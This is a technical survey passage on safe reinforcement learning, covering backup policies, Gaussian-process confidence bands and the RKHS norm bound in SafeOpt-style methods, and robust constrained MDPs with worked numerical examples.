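The most familiar initial safe policy is a passive stop. A robot on wheels can brake, and a parked robot stays where it is. To certify braking, the designer needs a lower limit on the deceleration instead of a full model, but that limit still describes the dynamics. A car travelling at 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres if it decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, but on ice, at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 200. The place where the system stops must also be safe. In one of the navigation tasks in the SOOPER experiments, a robot that stops inside a hazard zone incurs a cost at every step it stays there. In a version of that task with a smaller goal, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method whose backup policy was to brake. Braking satisfied the constraint, but the agent learned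 more slowly because braking provided no information about where to go. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no state in which they can passively stop.

Simulator training can produce a cautious policy instead. For their simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies on many randomised versions of the simulator and added a penalty wherever the versions disagreed about the next state. A formal guarantee then needs a known bound on the difference between simulator and reality at every state and action. The real car stayed safe with a simulator-trained prior, but a successful run doesn't establish such a bound.

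A prior can also be trained on recorded data, with a penalty for leaving the situations that the data cover. Whoever collects the data then needs a safe way to act. In a second experiment with the real car, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on about ten minutes of driving, or 25,000 steps. The simulator-trained prior from the first experiment did the driving, so the data-based prior relied on the simulator too.

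The most direct proposal is to assume an emergency stop. Wendl and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, MASE, that relies on an action that can "stop time" in any state, an assumption they call restrictive. With such an action, the learner can always escape before a violation, so nobody has to certify a backup policy. Software that an operator can pause may come close to meeting this assumption. The assumption is false for a moving car, which takes time and distance to stop.

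### Safe policies that exploration cannot reach

Even a perfectly safe initial policy limits what a safe agent can learn. For example, a robot running toward a ditch might be able to stop at the edge at low speed and jump across at high speed, but fall in at medium speed. If it starts with slow approaches, it can speed up gradually and remain safe until it is too fast to stop. The fast approach is also safe, but the robot can't reach it gradually without trying speeds at which it falls.

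*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* defines this limit precisely. Its agent learns during a single run without resets. A policy is pessimistically safe if it satisfies the constraints and returns to the seed set under all dynamics that are still plausible. It is optimistically safe if it does so, with a small margin, under at least one of those dynamics. The set of policies that are actually safe lies between these two sets.

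The agent explores by choosing a plan that is safe under every plausible model of the dynamics and would visit a poorly understood state under at least one of them. The agent learns from what it observes if the system reaches that state, and otherwise learns that the model predicting the visit was wrong. It repeats this until no such plan remains.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is safe at all times and stops exploring after a bounded number of rounds. By then, up to a small tolerance, the pessimistically safe group includes every truly safe policy that a continuous path of safe policies connects to the starting group. The paper says that an agent "cannot hope to discover" disconnected safe policies, because it would have to try possibly unsafe ones to reach them. The robot at the ditch might still certify the jump without attempting it, if running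 on flat ground revealed enough about jumping, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

The paper's second algorithm, which also maximises reward, finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the best one in the connected group. If the best policy overall is outside that group, the agent earns less reward than that policy would. The seed set must also meet strong conditions. A known controller must keep the system inside it under all plausible dynamics, and the agent must be able to steer between any two of its states within a fixed time. The second algorithm's guarantee also assumes that the dynamics inside the seed set are already known to within a small error.

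SOOPER, by contrast, is proven to converge to the best safe policy without any condition about connected policies. Its prior policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, so it has some chance of taking every allowed action, including those the best policy would take. This can still be safe because SOOPER limits only the average cost, and a rare bad action adds little to an average. Such a prior would not qualify as safe under a constraint that must hold at every step. The bound on lost reward contains a factor of exp(D²/2σ²), where D is the size of the action range and σ is the spread of the noise. For D = 2 and σ = 0.2, this factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The proof therefore gives little information about how long convergence would take with a cautious, nearly deterministic prior.

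### Starting without a known safe policy

In small CMDPs with finitely many states, theorists can measure how much a known safe policy helps by dropping the assumption that the agent has one. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which studies agents with several competing rewards, such as speed and energy use. Like Liu and colleagues, they first assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its expected costs. With high probability, this knowledge is enough to keep every policy the agent runs safe. They suggest a rule-based driving controller with strict speed limits as an example of such a policy.

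The assumption that the agent knows a safe policy and its costs can be weakened in two stages. If the agent knows the policy but not its costs, it can still avoid all violations by estimating the costs conservatively. This is plausible because the agent can measure the costs by running the policy, which is safe by assumption. If the agent knows neither, it must first search for a strictly safe policy and estimate its costs. It may violate the constraints during this phase, but the total violation stays below a constant. Knowing the safe policy therefore matters much more than knowing its costs.

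Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a constraint applies to d steps of an episode. (In this paper d is a number of steps, not a budget.) One episode can therefore exceed a limit by at most d, and a phase of t_s episodes by at most d·t_s in total. With a constraint on 20 steps and a phase of 500 episodes, this rough bound is 10,000 units of cost.

The phase gets longer as the safety margin shrinks, where the margin is the gap between a constraint's limit and the cost of the safest policies. To recognise a policy as safe, the agent has to estimate its cost with an error smaller than the margin. The number of episodes needed for an error of m grows roughly as 1/m², so halving the margin roughly quadruples both the number of episodes and the bound on violations. The margin depends on the unknown dynamics, so unless the designer knows it from another source, they can't work out before training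 how many unsafe episodes the agent will need.

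## How do confidence bounds on learned dynamics produce a guarantee, and when do they fail?

Several of the methods described so far need a well-calibrated model, which usually comes from Gaussian-process regression. A theorem uses the regression's error estimates to construct a band around the prediction that contains the unknown function, and a short proof then derives safety from the band. The theorem requires a limit B on how rough the unknown function can be, and nobody has a reliable way to find B for a real system.

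### From measurements to predictions with error estimates

Suppose the designer of the leaning object has a nominal model, x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5u, but suspects that it leaves something out:

x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5u + g(x, u)

The function g is the model error, perhaps caused by friction in a joint. After each step, the agent reads the new lean from a slightly noisy sensor and subtracts 1.2x + 0.5u, which leaves a noisy measurement of g at that state and input.

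Gaussian-process regression estimates g from such measurements. The designer first chooses a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that expresses how closely the values of g at two points z and z′ should be related. (A point here is a state together with an input.) A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−r²/2ℓ²),

where r is the distance between the points and ℓ is a length scale that the designer sets. The kernel equals 1 when the points coincide, 0.61 when they are one length scale apart and 0.01 at three length scales.

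After a single measurement y at the point z₁, with noise variance λ, the regression predicts

μ(z) = k(z, z₁)·y / (1 + λ), with σ(z)² = 1 − k(z, z₁)² / (1 + λ).

Here μ is the posterior mean, the best guess at g given the data, and σ is the posterior standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so λ = 0.01, and the reading is 0.5. At the measured point, the regression predicts 0.495 with σ = 0.10. One length scale away, it predicts 0.30 with σ = 0.80. Three length scales away, it predicts almost 0 with σ close to 1, as it would without data. Four readings at the same point reduce σ there to 0.05. For measurements at different points, the formulas have the same form, with matrices in place of single numbers.

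### How wide does the band have to be?

A band of μ ± 2σ is not enough for a safety proof, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. A bell curve has about 95% of its probability within two standard deviations, but that figure applies to one point at a time, and the agent needs a band that holds at every point and after every new measurement. Using it also assumes that g is a random draw from a distribution that the kernel describes, whereas the friction in a particular machine is a fixed function and only the sensor noise is random.

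The proofs therefore multiply σ by a larger factor β. A widely used result, which Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan published in 2017, leads to

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ))).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function then lies within βσ of the prediction at all points and times.

- B is the RKHS norm bound, a cap on how large and how rough the unknown function may be, as measured by the kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that can be built from the kernel.)
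- γ is the maximum information gain, the most that this number of measurements could reveal about the function if the agent had placed them as informatively as possible.
- d is the number of state coordinates. The agent learns a separate function for each, and they share the allowed failure probability.
- δ is the probability that the band may fail.

The formula is for a noise scale of 1, meaning the noise is no stronger than the level entered in the regression. If the noise is R times as strong, the square root must be multiplied by R.

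With B = 2, γ = 10, d = 1 and δ = 0.01, β is about 7.6. Where σ = 0.05, the band is ±0.38, almost four times as wide as ±2σ. With B = 8, β rises to 13.6 and the band widens to ±0.68. Requiring more certainty widens the band much less, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With B = 2, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises β only from 7.6 to 8.4.

γ can make the band wider than necessary because it is the information gain from the most informative measurements possible. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a bound from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, which uses the information gain from the measurements actually taken. Suppose the agent takes ten readings at one point, with a noise level of 0.1. Their information gain is ½·ln(1 + 10/0.01) = 3.5, while ten readings at widely separated points would have a gain of 23. With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the formula with γ gives β = 9.6 and the thesis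 bound gives 6.0, but both still depend on B.

### From the band to safety

Let E be the event that the band contains g at every point and after every measurement. By the theorem, E has probability at least 1 − δ, and the rest of the argument does not involve probability.

Suppose the agent has found a set C of safe states such that, from each state in C, some allowed push keeps the whole predicted interval

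1.2x + 0.5u + μ ± βσ

inside C. The object starts in C, and the agent uses only pushes of this kind. If E holds, the true next state lies in the predicted interval, so it lies in C. The same reasoning applies to the step after that, and by induction the object never leaves C.

All the randomness is in E, so a run of a million steps has the same guarantee as a run of ten. The agent can also keep learning during the run, because E covers the band after any number of measurements. In Goodall's recovery-based shield, by contrast, the guarantee weakens with every step.

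The width of the band determines whether a suitable set C exists. For simplicity, let μ be 0 and the band have the same width everywhere. The strongest push removes 0.5 from the next lean. With a band of ±0.38, the worst case after the strongest push is 1.2x − 0.5 + 0.38 = 1.2x − 0.12, which is no larger than x only if x is at most 0.6. The agent can therefore certify the set [−0.6, 0.6], even if the real object would be safe in all of [−1, 1]. With a band of ±0.68, the agent cannot certify any set, because the possible model error is larger than the effect of the strongest push.

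To certify all of [−1, 1], the agent needs a band of ±0.3. With B = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, about seven readings at a point narrow the band to that width there. With B = 8, it takes about 21. The agent needs a safe way to collect these readings, which is why these methods start from a seed set or a trusted controller.

### SafeOpt and its extension to dynamics

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause introduced in 2015, popularized this kind of argument. It tunes the settings of a system, such as the gains of a flight controller, by trying them out. Each setting x has an unknown performance f(x), and the algorithm must never try one with f(x) below a threshold h. Each trial is a complete run of the system, so SafeOpt learns how performance depends on the settings without modeling the dynamics step by step. The designer supplies a few settings known to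 be safe. SafeOpt then repeats four steps.

1. Compute the band for f from the measurements so far and intersect it with all earlier bands.
2. Enlarge the set of safe settings. A new setting x′ counts as safe if, for some setting x already in the set, the lower edge of the band at x, minus L times the distance from x to x′, is at least h. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast f can change.
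3. Among the safe settings, mark those that could be the best one and those that could lead to new safe settings.
4. Try the marked setting with the widest band.

For example, if h = 0, L = 2 and the lower edge at some safe setting is 0.6, then every setting within a distance of 0.3 is safe too. The safety proof is the same induction as before. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotor controllers, deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator.

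In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause extended the idea to learned dynamics in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. Their agent starts with a policy that stabilises the system in a small region and learns the dynamics by Gaussian-process regression. The algorithm finds where the policy is safe using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system settles. It checks on a fine grid of states that this quantity falls at the next step for all dynamics inside the band, adding a Lipschitz margin to cover the states between grid points. The system cannot leave a region that passes this check, so the agent can collect data there. The data narrow the band, so the algorithm can certify a larger region and improve the policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated inverted pendulum.

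Whether the unknown function is performance or dynamics, the designer has to supply several things before the first trial.

- The noise level. This is the easiest to obtain, because the designer can repeat a trial that is known to be safe and see how much the readings vary.
- The Lipschitz constant L. An engineer can at least interpret it as a limit on a slope.
- The kernel, including its length scale.
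- The bound B.

### Why B is hard to know

The RKHS norm measures the size of a function in terms of the kernel-shaped bumps that add up to it. For a kernel with k(z, z) = 1, the function f = Σ αᵢ·k(·, zᵢ) is a sum of bumps with heights αᵢ centred at the points zᵢ, and its squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ·k(zᵢ, zⱼ). One bump of height 2 therefore has a norm of 2.

Sharp changes make the norm large. If f equals 1 at one point and −1 at another, its squared norm is at least 2/(1 − k), where k is the kernel's value between the two points. If the points are far apart, k is close to 0 and the minimum norm is about 1.4. The minimum rises to about 4 when they are half a length scale apart, and to about 14 at a seventh of a length scale. The same function can have a small norm under one length scale and a large norm under another, so B has no meaning until the designer has fixed the kernel.

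For some functions no finite B exists. Suppose the model uses 0.5 for the effect of a push on the leaning object, but the true value is 0.6. The model error is then a straight line, g = 0.1u. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) point out that straight lines do not belong to the space of the squared-exponential kernel. No B is therefore valid for this error, which may be the simplest mistake in the model. They add a second, linear kernel to handle such errors.

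Fiedler and colleagues review the known ways of expressing the RKHS norm. One treats it as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation, and another as a weighted sum of the function's coefficients. Others search over the function's values at finitely many points. All of these require detailed knowledge of the function, which the designer lacks. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a shorter paper for control engineers, that it is currently impossible to derive an upper bound on the norm from typical engineering knowledge.

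Measurements alone don't give an upper bound on the norm either. The values 1 and −1 at two nearby points show that the norm is at least a certain size, but the function may also swing at unmeasured points between them. The designer also can't try several values of B and keep one that works, because the method is supposed to prevent unsafe trials.

### What happens when β or B is wrong?

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by setting β to a constant. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations with β = 2, 3 and 4, and write that they know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically valid value.

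They tested the choice β = 2 on 100 random functions on the interval [−2, 2], each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed inside the band over the whole interval. On average it left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions, so the heuristic was much worse for some functions than for others. All the measurements came from [0, 1], a quarter of the interval, so some of the failures were probably far from any data, where a cautious agent would not yet go.

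Their next experiment measured safety directly by running SafeOpt. They set the threshold h slightly below each function's average value, so that part of the interval was unsafe, and gave the algorithm a correct Lipschitz constant, computed from the true function. Each run started from settings known to be safe and lasted 20 trials. They ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions and set δ = 0.01 wherever they used the valid formula for β. "Final performance" is the function's value at the setting the algorithm selected as best, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the maximum.

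| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

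The row with B = 2.5 shows why an average can mislead. Its average rate of unsafe runs, 0.859%, is below the permitted 1%. But the theorem guarantees a rate of at most 1% for *each* function that satisfies its assumptions, and for the worst function the rate was more than 13 times as high. A designer has one machine with one unknown function and can't tell whether that function is an easy one.

A deliberately large B doesn't solve the problem. With B at twice its true value, the algorithm was always safe, but more than two thirds of the runs never started exploring. Even with the correct B, 30% of runs never started. Fiedler and colleagues add that it is unclear what a cautious guess would be, since engineers have little sense of what RKHS norm is typical.

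A kernel with the wrong length scale can also cause unsafe trials. When the regression used four times the true length scale, Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of the 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above the permitted 1%. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

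The experiments used artificial functions of one variable, so their violation rates don't carry over to any particular machine. Versions of SafeOpt with a constant β have also worked well on real hardware. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge this but conclude that the algorithms as implemented are "cautious" and do not enforce hard safety limits. That may be enough for a robot that can survive a few falls, but when one failure would injure a patient, the designer is relying on a heuristic rather than the theorem.

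### Replacing B with a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), whose safety does not depend on B, the kernel or β. It requires the Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise never exceeds. After a trial at setting x with reading y, another setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ h.

The proof is that the true performance at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L times the distance from x to x′. If both assumptions hold, no trial is unsafe, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee allows a failure probability of δ.

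LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad model can now only waste trials. The designer can therefore set β freely. In the experiment described above, LoSBO with β = 2 had no unsafe trials, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start. Its final performance was 90.90%, better than any version of SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases.

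Designers still have to find a value for L. Fiedler and colleagues argue that it can come from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation, and that control engineers already work with such limits. But in their experiments they computed L from the true function and added 10%, so they did not test LoSBO with an L that is too small. In that case, a designer could accept unsafe settings. Suppose a reading of 0.7 has a noise limit of 0.1 and h = 0. A designer who believes that L = 2 will accept settings up to 0.3 away, but if L is really 4, performance at that distance could be as low as 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

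The slope can also be extremely steep close to where a system becomes unstable. Suppose the controller for the leaning object is u = −Kx, with b = 0.5 and no limit on the push. Each step then multiplies the lean by 1.2 − 0.5K. With K = 0.41 the factor is 0.995, and a lean of 1 shrinks to 0.08 after 500 steps. With K = 0.39 the factor is 1.005, and the lean grows to 12. If performance is minus the final lean, lowering K by 0.02 reduces performance by about 12, so L must be at least 600. A limit on the slope that holds everywhere, including this region, allows only tiny changes in K even where the true function is nearly flat. The limit also depends on the dynamics, because the steep region is at K = 0.4 only if b = 0.5.

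### Estimating B from data

Abdullah Tokmak and colleagues object that the Lipschitz constant is usually unknown too, and that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. They keep B but estimate it during learning. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of functions that fit the measurements so far, up to noise, and are random elsewhere. The norm of each function is known because the algorithm constructed it. *PACSBO* averages these norms, adds a margin for the finite number of samples, and requires B to be at least this large.

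In an example where the true norm was 1, the required value was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate improves because more measurements limit how far the random functions can differ from the true one. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for smaller regions around the data, because a function is often smoother in the region already explored than over its whole domain.

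The theorem behind PACSBO assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions for which this is false, especially when there are few measurements and the true norm is very large. The theorem also covers only the estimate of B, and they leave a proof of safety to future work. The algorithm had no failures in a test on a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm.

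A later version, from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), includes a safety proof. It generates 1,000 random functions at each stage, discards some of those with the largest norms and sets B to the largest norm that remains. If the true function's norm is one more draw from the same distribution, it is unlikely to be larger than nearly all the others. A formula determines how many functions can be discarded. With the paper's settings, it is nearly 80 of the 1,000, and B is then large enough with a probability of at least 90%.

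The theorem guarantees safe learning with a probability of about 89%, which is this 90% multiplied by the band's 99% reliability. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence, because the random functions might be an unrepresentative sample. A designer who wants a stronger guarantee can discard fewer functions, but this makes B larger and exploration slower.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions, and it was too small for 2 of them. This is better than the theorem requires, but they built the test functions in much the same way as the random functions inside the algorithm, so the assumption that both come from the same distribution was more likely to hold. In less artificial tests, they trained policies for six simulated control tasks, changed the simulators, for example by adding wind, and let the algorithm adjust the policies under the changed conditions. It improved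 the reward in every task without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt had frequent violations with a small guessed B, and with a large one it usually either barely explored or stopped early. The method also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

Instead of requiring a known B, the method assumes that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is fixed, that nobody can sample from "nature's probability space", and that their choice of random functions amounts to a prior belief about the system. If the true function has a sharp feature between the measured points, of a kind that the random functions rarely have, the estimate of B can be too small and the data will not show it. However, unlike a fixed guess, the estimate does grow when measurements reveal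 unexpected roughness.

### Larger data sets and other margins

Gaussian-process regression is slow for large data sets because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Engineers often use faster approximations, but the theorem for β applies to the exact method. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a common approximation usually underestimates the uncertainty. Instead of a Gaussian-process band, the paper's controller uses a safety margin based on its past prediction errors, and widens or narrows the margin as new errors come in.

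In simulations of a cart with a pole, where the nominal model had the wrong masses and length, all 100 runs were safe with this margin and 19 were safe without it. For a quadrotor with the wrong mass and an unmodelled wind, 98 runs were safe with the margin and none without it. The method needs no B, but past errors are weak evidence about states the system has never visited. A band that holds everywhere also covers those states, if B is right.

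Jagdt and colleagues keep the band but reduce the computation it requires. They approximate the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine waves, so the computation for each prediction depends on the number of waves, not the number of measurements. Leaving out the remaining waves introduces an additional error, for which they prove an upper limit proportional to B. Adding this limit to the band restores the guarantee.

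In predictive control, the controller uses the band to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. For each planned step, it calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach if the true dynamics lie in the band. These regions must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie where a backup controller can take over. If such a plan exists at the start, the system satisfies its constraints at all times with a probability of at least 1 − dδ, where δ is now the failure probability for each of the d state coordinates. The simulated pendulum has two coordinates and δ = 0.05, so the guaranteed probability is at least 90%. The new method explored about as well as exact Gaussian-process regression, and its computing time hardly changed as the data set grew.

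The nominal model in this test used a mass of 0.149 kilograms, and the true value was 0.150, so the controller had little to learn. Jagdt and colleagues set B to 20 for each coordinate after a separate calculation from noise-free samples of the difference between the nominal model and the true dynamics. A simulator can provide such samples, but a physical pendulum provides only noisy ones. Jagdt and colleagues do not address how to find B for a real system and refer readers to other work on the problem, including that of Tokmak and colleagues.

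## What does it take to be safe under every model in an uncertainty set?

A confidence band around learned dynamics is one kind of uncertainty set, since every function inside the band could be the true dynamics. For systems with finitely many states and random outcomes, researchers usually define the set as every model within some distance of a nominal model, then look for a policy that meets the constraint under all of them.

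This problem is the robust constrained Markov decision process, or robust CMDP. Let R(π, P) be the expected total reward of policy π under dynamics P, let C(π, P) be its expected total cost, and let 𝒫 be the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

min R(π, P), subject to max C(π, P) ≤ d,

where the minimum and the maximum both run over every P in 𝒫. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the theory without constraints in 2005. Around 2020, Russel and colleagues added constraints, and Mankowitz and colleagues applied the idea to simulated control tasks.

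### An opponent who picks the dynamics

A robust CMDP is like a game in which an opponent sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst dynamics in the set. How hard the game is to solve depends on whether the opponent's choice in one state constrains its choices in others.

In most papers, the opponent's choice of model in one state does not limit its choices in other states. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if it has a separate set for each state and action, so that the opponent's choice for one pair does not limit its choice for any other. A set is s-rectangular if it has a separate set for each state, in which case a single limit on the opponent's changes may cover all the actions available there. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, relates (s, a)-rectangular sets to games in which the players take turns and s-rectangular sets to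 games in which they move at the same time.

Rectangularity makes the worst case computable because the opponent's choices are independent, so an algorithm can work backwards from the end of the episode and find the worst dynamics for one state at a time. For general sets, even computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*), so probably no algorithm is fast on every instance. Computing the worst case can also be hard for rectangular sets. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi (2026) proves that a standard algorithm is efficient for two ways of measuring distance between models and gives hardness results for others.

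### How far apart are two models?

To define the set, the designer needs a distance between two probability distributions over the next state. Three are common.

- Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
- Wasserstein distance multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves, so it requires a distance between states.

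Suppose the nominal model gives a robot a 0.01 probability of a collision at each step. With a total-variation radius of 0.02, the true probability can be as high as 0.03. A KL radius of about 0.013 also allows 0.03, but it lets a probability of 0.5 rise to 0.58 and keeps a probability of zero at zero. A KL set of this kind therefore excludes every event to which the nominal model gives zero probability, such as a fall into a hole missing from the map.

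Total variation has the opposite weakness, because it lets the opponent add 0.02 to the probability of any event, including a jump to the far side of the building in a single step. A Wasserstein set limits long jumps. With a radius of 0.02 metres, the opponent can move 2% of the probability by one metre or 0.2% by ten metres.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) argues that early uncertainty sets, which used norms or intervals, captured real mismatch poorly, and that Wasserstein balls and divergence-based sets match statistical uncertainty better. Exact solutions for these newer sets take a lot of computation, so many methods approximate the solutions.

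### One robust step, repeated ten times

The Bellman equation, the basic recursion of reinforcement learning, calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version uses the worst distribution in the set instead of the nominal one. For the robot, let Vₖ be the worst-case probability of a collision within k more steps, with V₀ = 0. Then

Vₖ = max over p of [p + (1 − p)·Vₖ₋₁],

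where p can be anything from 0 to 0.03. The expression grows with p, so the opponent always picks 0.03. This gives V₁ = 0.03, V₂ = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0591, and V₁₀ = 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Under the nominal model, the ten-step risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

If the designer allows a 10% risk over ten steps, the policy passes under the nominal model and fails under the robust one. It would pass under the robust model only if the radius were below about 0.0005.

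With more than two possible next states, the worst distribution within a total-variation radius ρ is still easy to find. The opponent takes probability ρ away from the best next states and gives it to the worst one. In large state spaces nobody can list all the next states, but Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, use a formula that replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, η. If the worst state has value 0, the worst-case expected value is the maximum over η of

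(1 − ρ)·η − E[max(0, η − V)],

where V is the value of the next state and E is the average under the nominal model. Suppose V is 0 after a collision and 10 otherwise. The maximum is at η = 10, where the formula gives 9.8 − 0.1 = 9.7. This equals 0.97 × 10, the value when the collision probability is 0.03. The average involves only the nominal model, so a planner can estimate it by running its simulator.

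### Two worst cases at once

With a safety constraint, the model that is worst for reward may differ from the model that is worst for safety. This undermines the usual method for solving CMDPs.

In the usual method, the learner maximises reward minus λ times the constraint violation, while the algorithm raises λ if the policy breaks the constraint and lowers it otherwise. This relies on strong duality, which means that with the right λ, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. Strong duality holds for CMDPs with known dynamics under mild conditions. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) noted that it might fail for robust CMDPs, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave an example where it does.

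Their example has two states, which we can think of as a robot's workplace and its charging station. At work, one action keeps the robot there. The other keeps it there with probability p and otherwise sends it to the charger, from which it always returns at the next step. Each step at work earns one unit of reward, and each step at the charger earns one unit of charge. A discount factor of 0.5 makes later steps count for less. The robot must collect a minimum amount of charge, and the designer knows only that p is between 0.25 and 0.75. Ma and colleagues print a minimum of 1, but the most any policy can guarantee is 2/9, so the following calculation uses their formulas with a minimum of 0.1.

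If p were known, reward and charge would always add up to 2, because the robot is in one of the two states at every step. The trade-off would be a straight line, and the best policy would earn a reward of 1.9. With p unknown, the worst p for reward is 0.25, because the robot then goes to the charger too often, and the worst p for charge is 0.75, because it then goes there too rarely. A policy that guarantees a charge of v therefore guarantees a reward of only (2 − v)/(1 + v). At v = 0.1 the guaranteed reward is 1.73, and the policy tries to charge 42% of the time.

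The curve (2 − v)/(1 + v) lies below the straight line between its two ends, which represent the policy that never tries to charge (charge 0, reward 2) and the policy that always tries (charge 0.22, reward 1.45). The Lagrangian problem can only find these two policies, so no multiplier leads the learner to the 42% policy. At any multiplier below about 2.45, the learner does best by never charging, which breaks the constraint. At any higher multiplier, it does best by always trying to charge, and the guaranteed reward falls to 1.45. The Lagrangian problem gives an optimal value of 1.75, the height of the straight line at v = 0.1, so the duality gap is about 0.03.

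The gap depends on which policies the agent may use. Suppose the robot flips a weighted coin once at the start, then always tries to charge with probability 45% and never tries with probability 55%. This policy reaches 1.75, but it satisfies the constraint only on average, since the robot never charges in 55% of its runs. Ma and colleagues exclude such policies because the robot would have to remember the coin flip, and they mention a proof of strong duality that uses a different class of policies. They also note that a gap does not prove that algorithms based on Lagrange multipliers fail to converge.

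Taking the worst case separately for reward and charge also makes the guarantee pessimistic. If p is 0.25, the 42% policy earns a reward of 1.73 and collects 0.27 units of charge. If p is 0.75, it earns 1.9 and collects 0.1. The guarantee combines the lower reward, 1.73, with the lower charge, 0.1, though no single model produces both.

Limiting the expected peak cost of a run can produce a duality gap even when the dynamics are known. In an example by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, one action earns a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and lets the run continue, while the other earns 4 at no cost and ends it. With a discount of 0.9 and a limit of 0.4 on the expected peak cost, the best policy earns 25.7, but the Lagrangian dual, which replaces the limit with a penalty, gives 64.8.

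### An algorithm without prices

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does not use Lagrange multipliers. It keeps a target for the reward and a tolerance δ. In each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case values for the reward and each constraint, using a separate worst-case model for each. Then it does one of three things.

1. If the policy meets every constraint and the reward target to within δ, the algorithm records the policy and sets the target to its worst-case reward.
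2. If the policy misses a constraint by more than δ, the algorithm changes the policy to improve that constraint.
3. If the policy meets the constraints but misses the reward target by more than δ, the algorithm changes the policy to improve the reward.

At the end, it returns the best policy it recorded.

The theorem guarantees that after T rounds, the expected shortfall in worst-case reward, compared with the best safe policy, is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus a term proportional to c. Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total-variation distance between two of its models. Each constraint's violation under its worst model is at most δ, a bound of the same form. More rounds shrink the first term toward zero but not the second, so the violation the theorem allows grows with the diameter of the set. A designer could compensate by tightening each limit by δ,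 if some policy meets the tighter limits. The first version of the paper omitted the dependence on c, and Ma and colleagues corrected it after other researchers found the error in open review.

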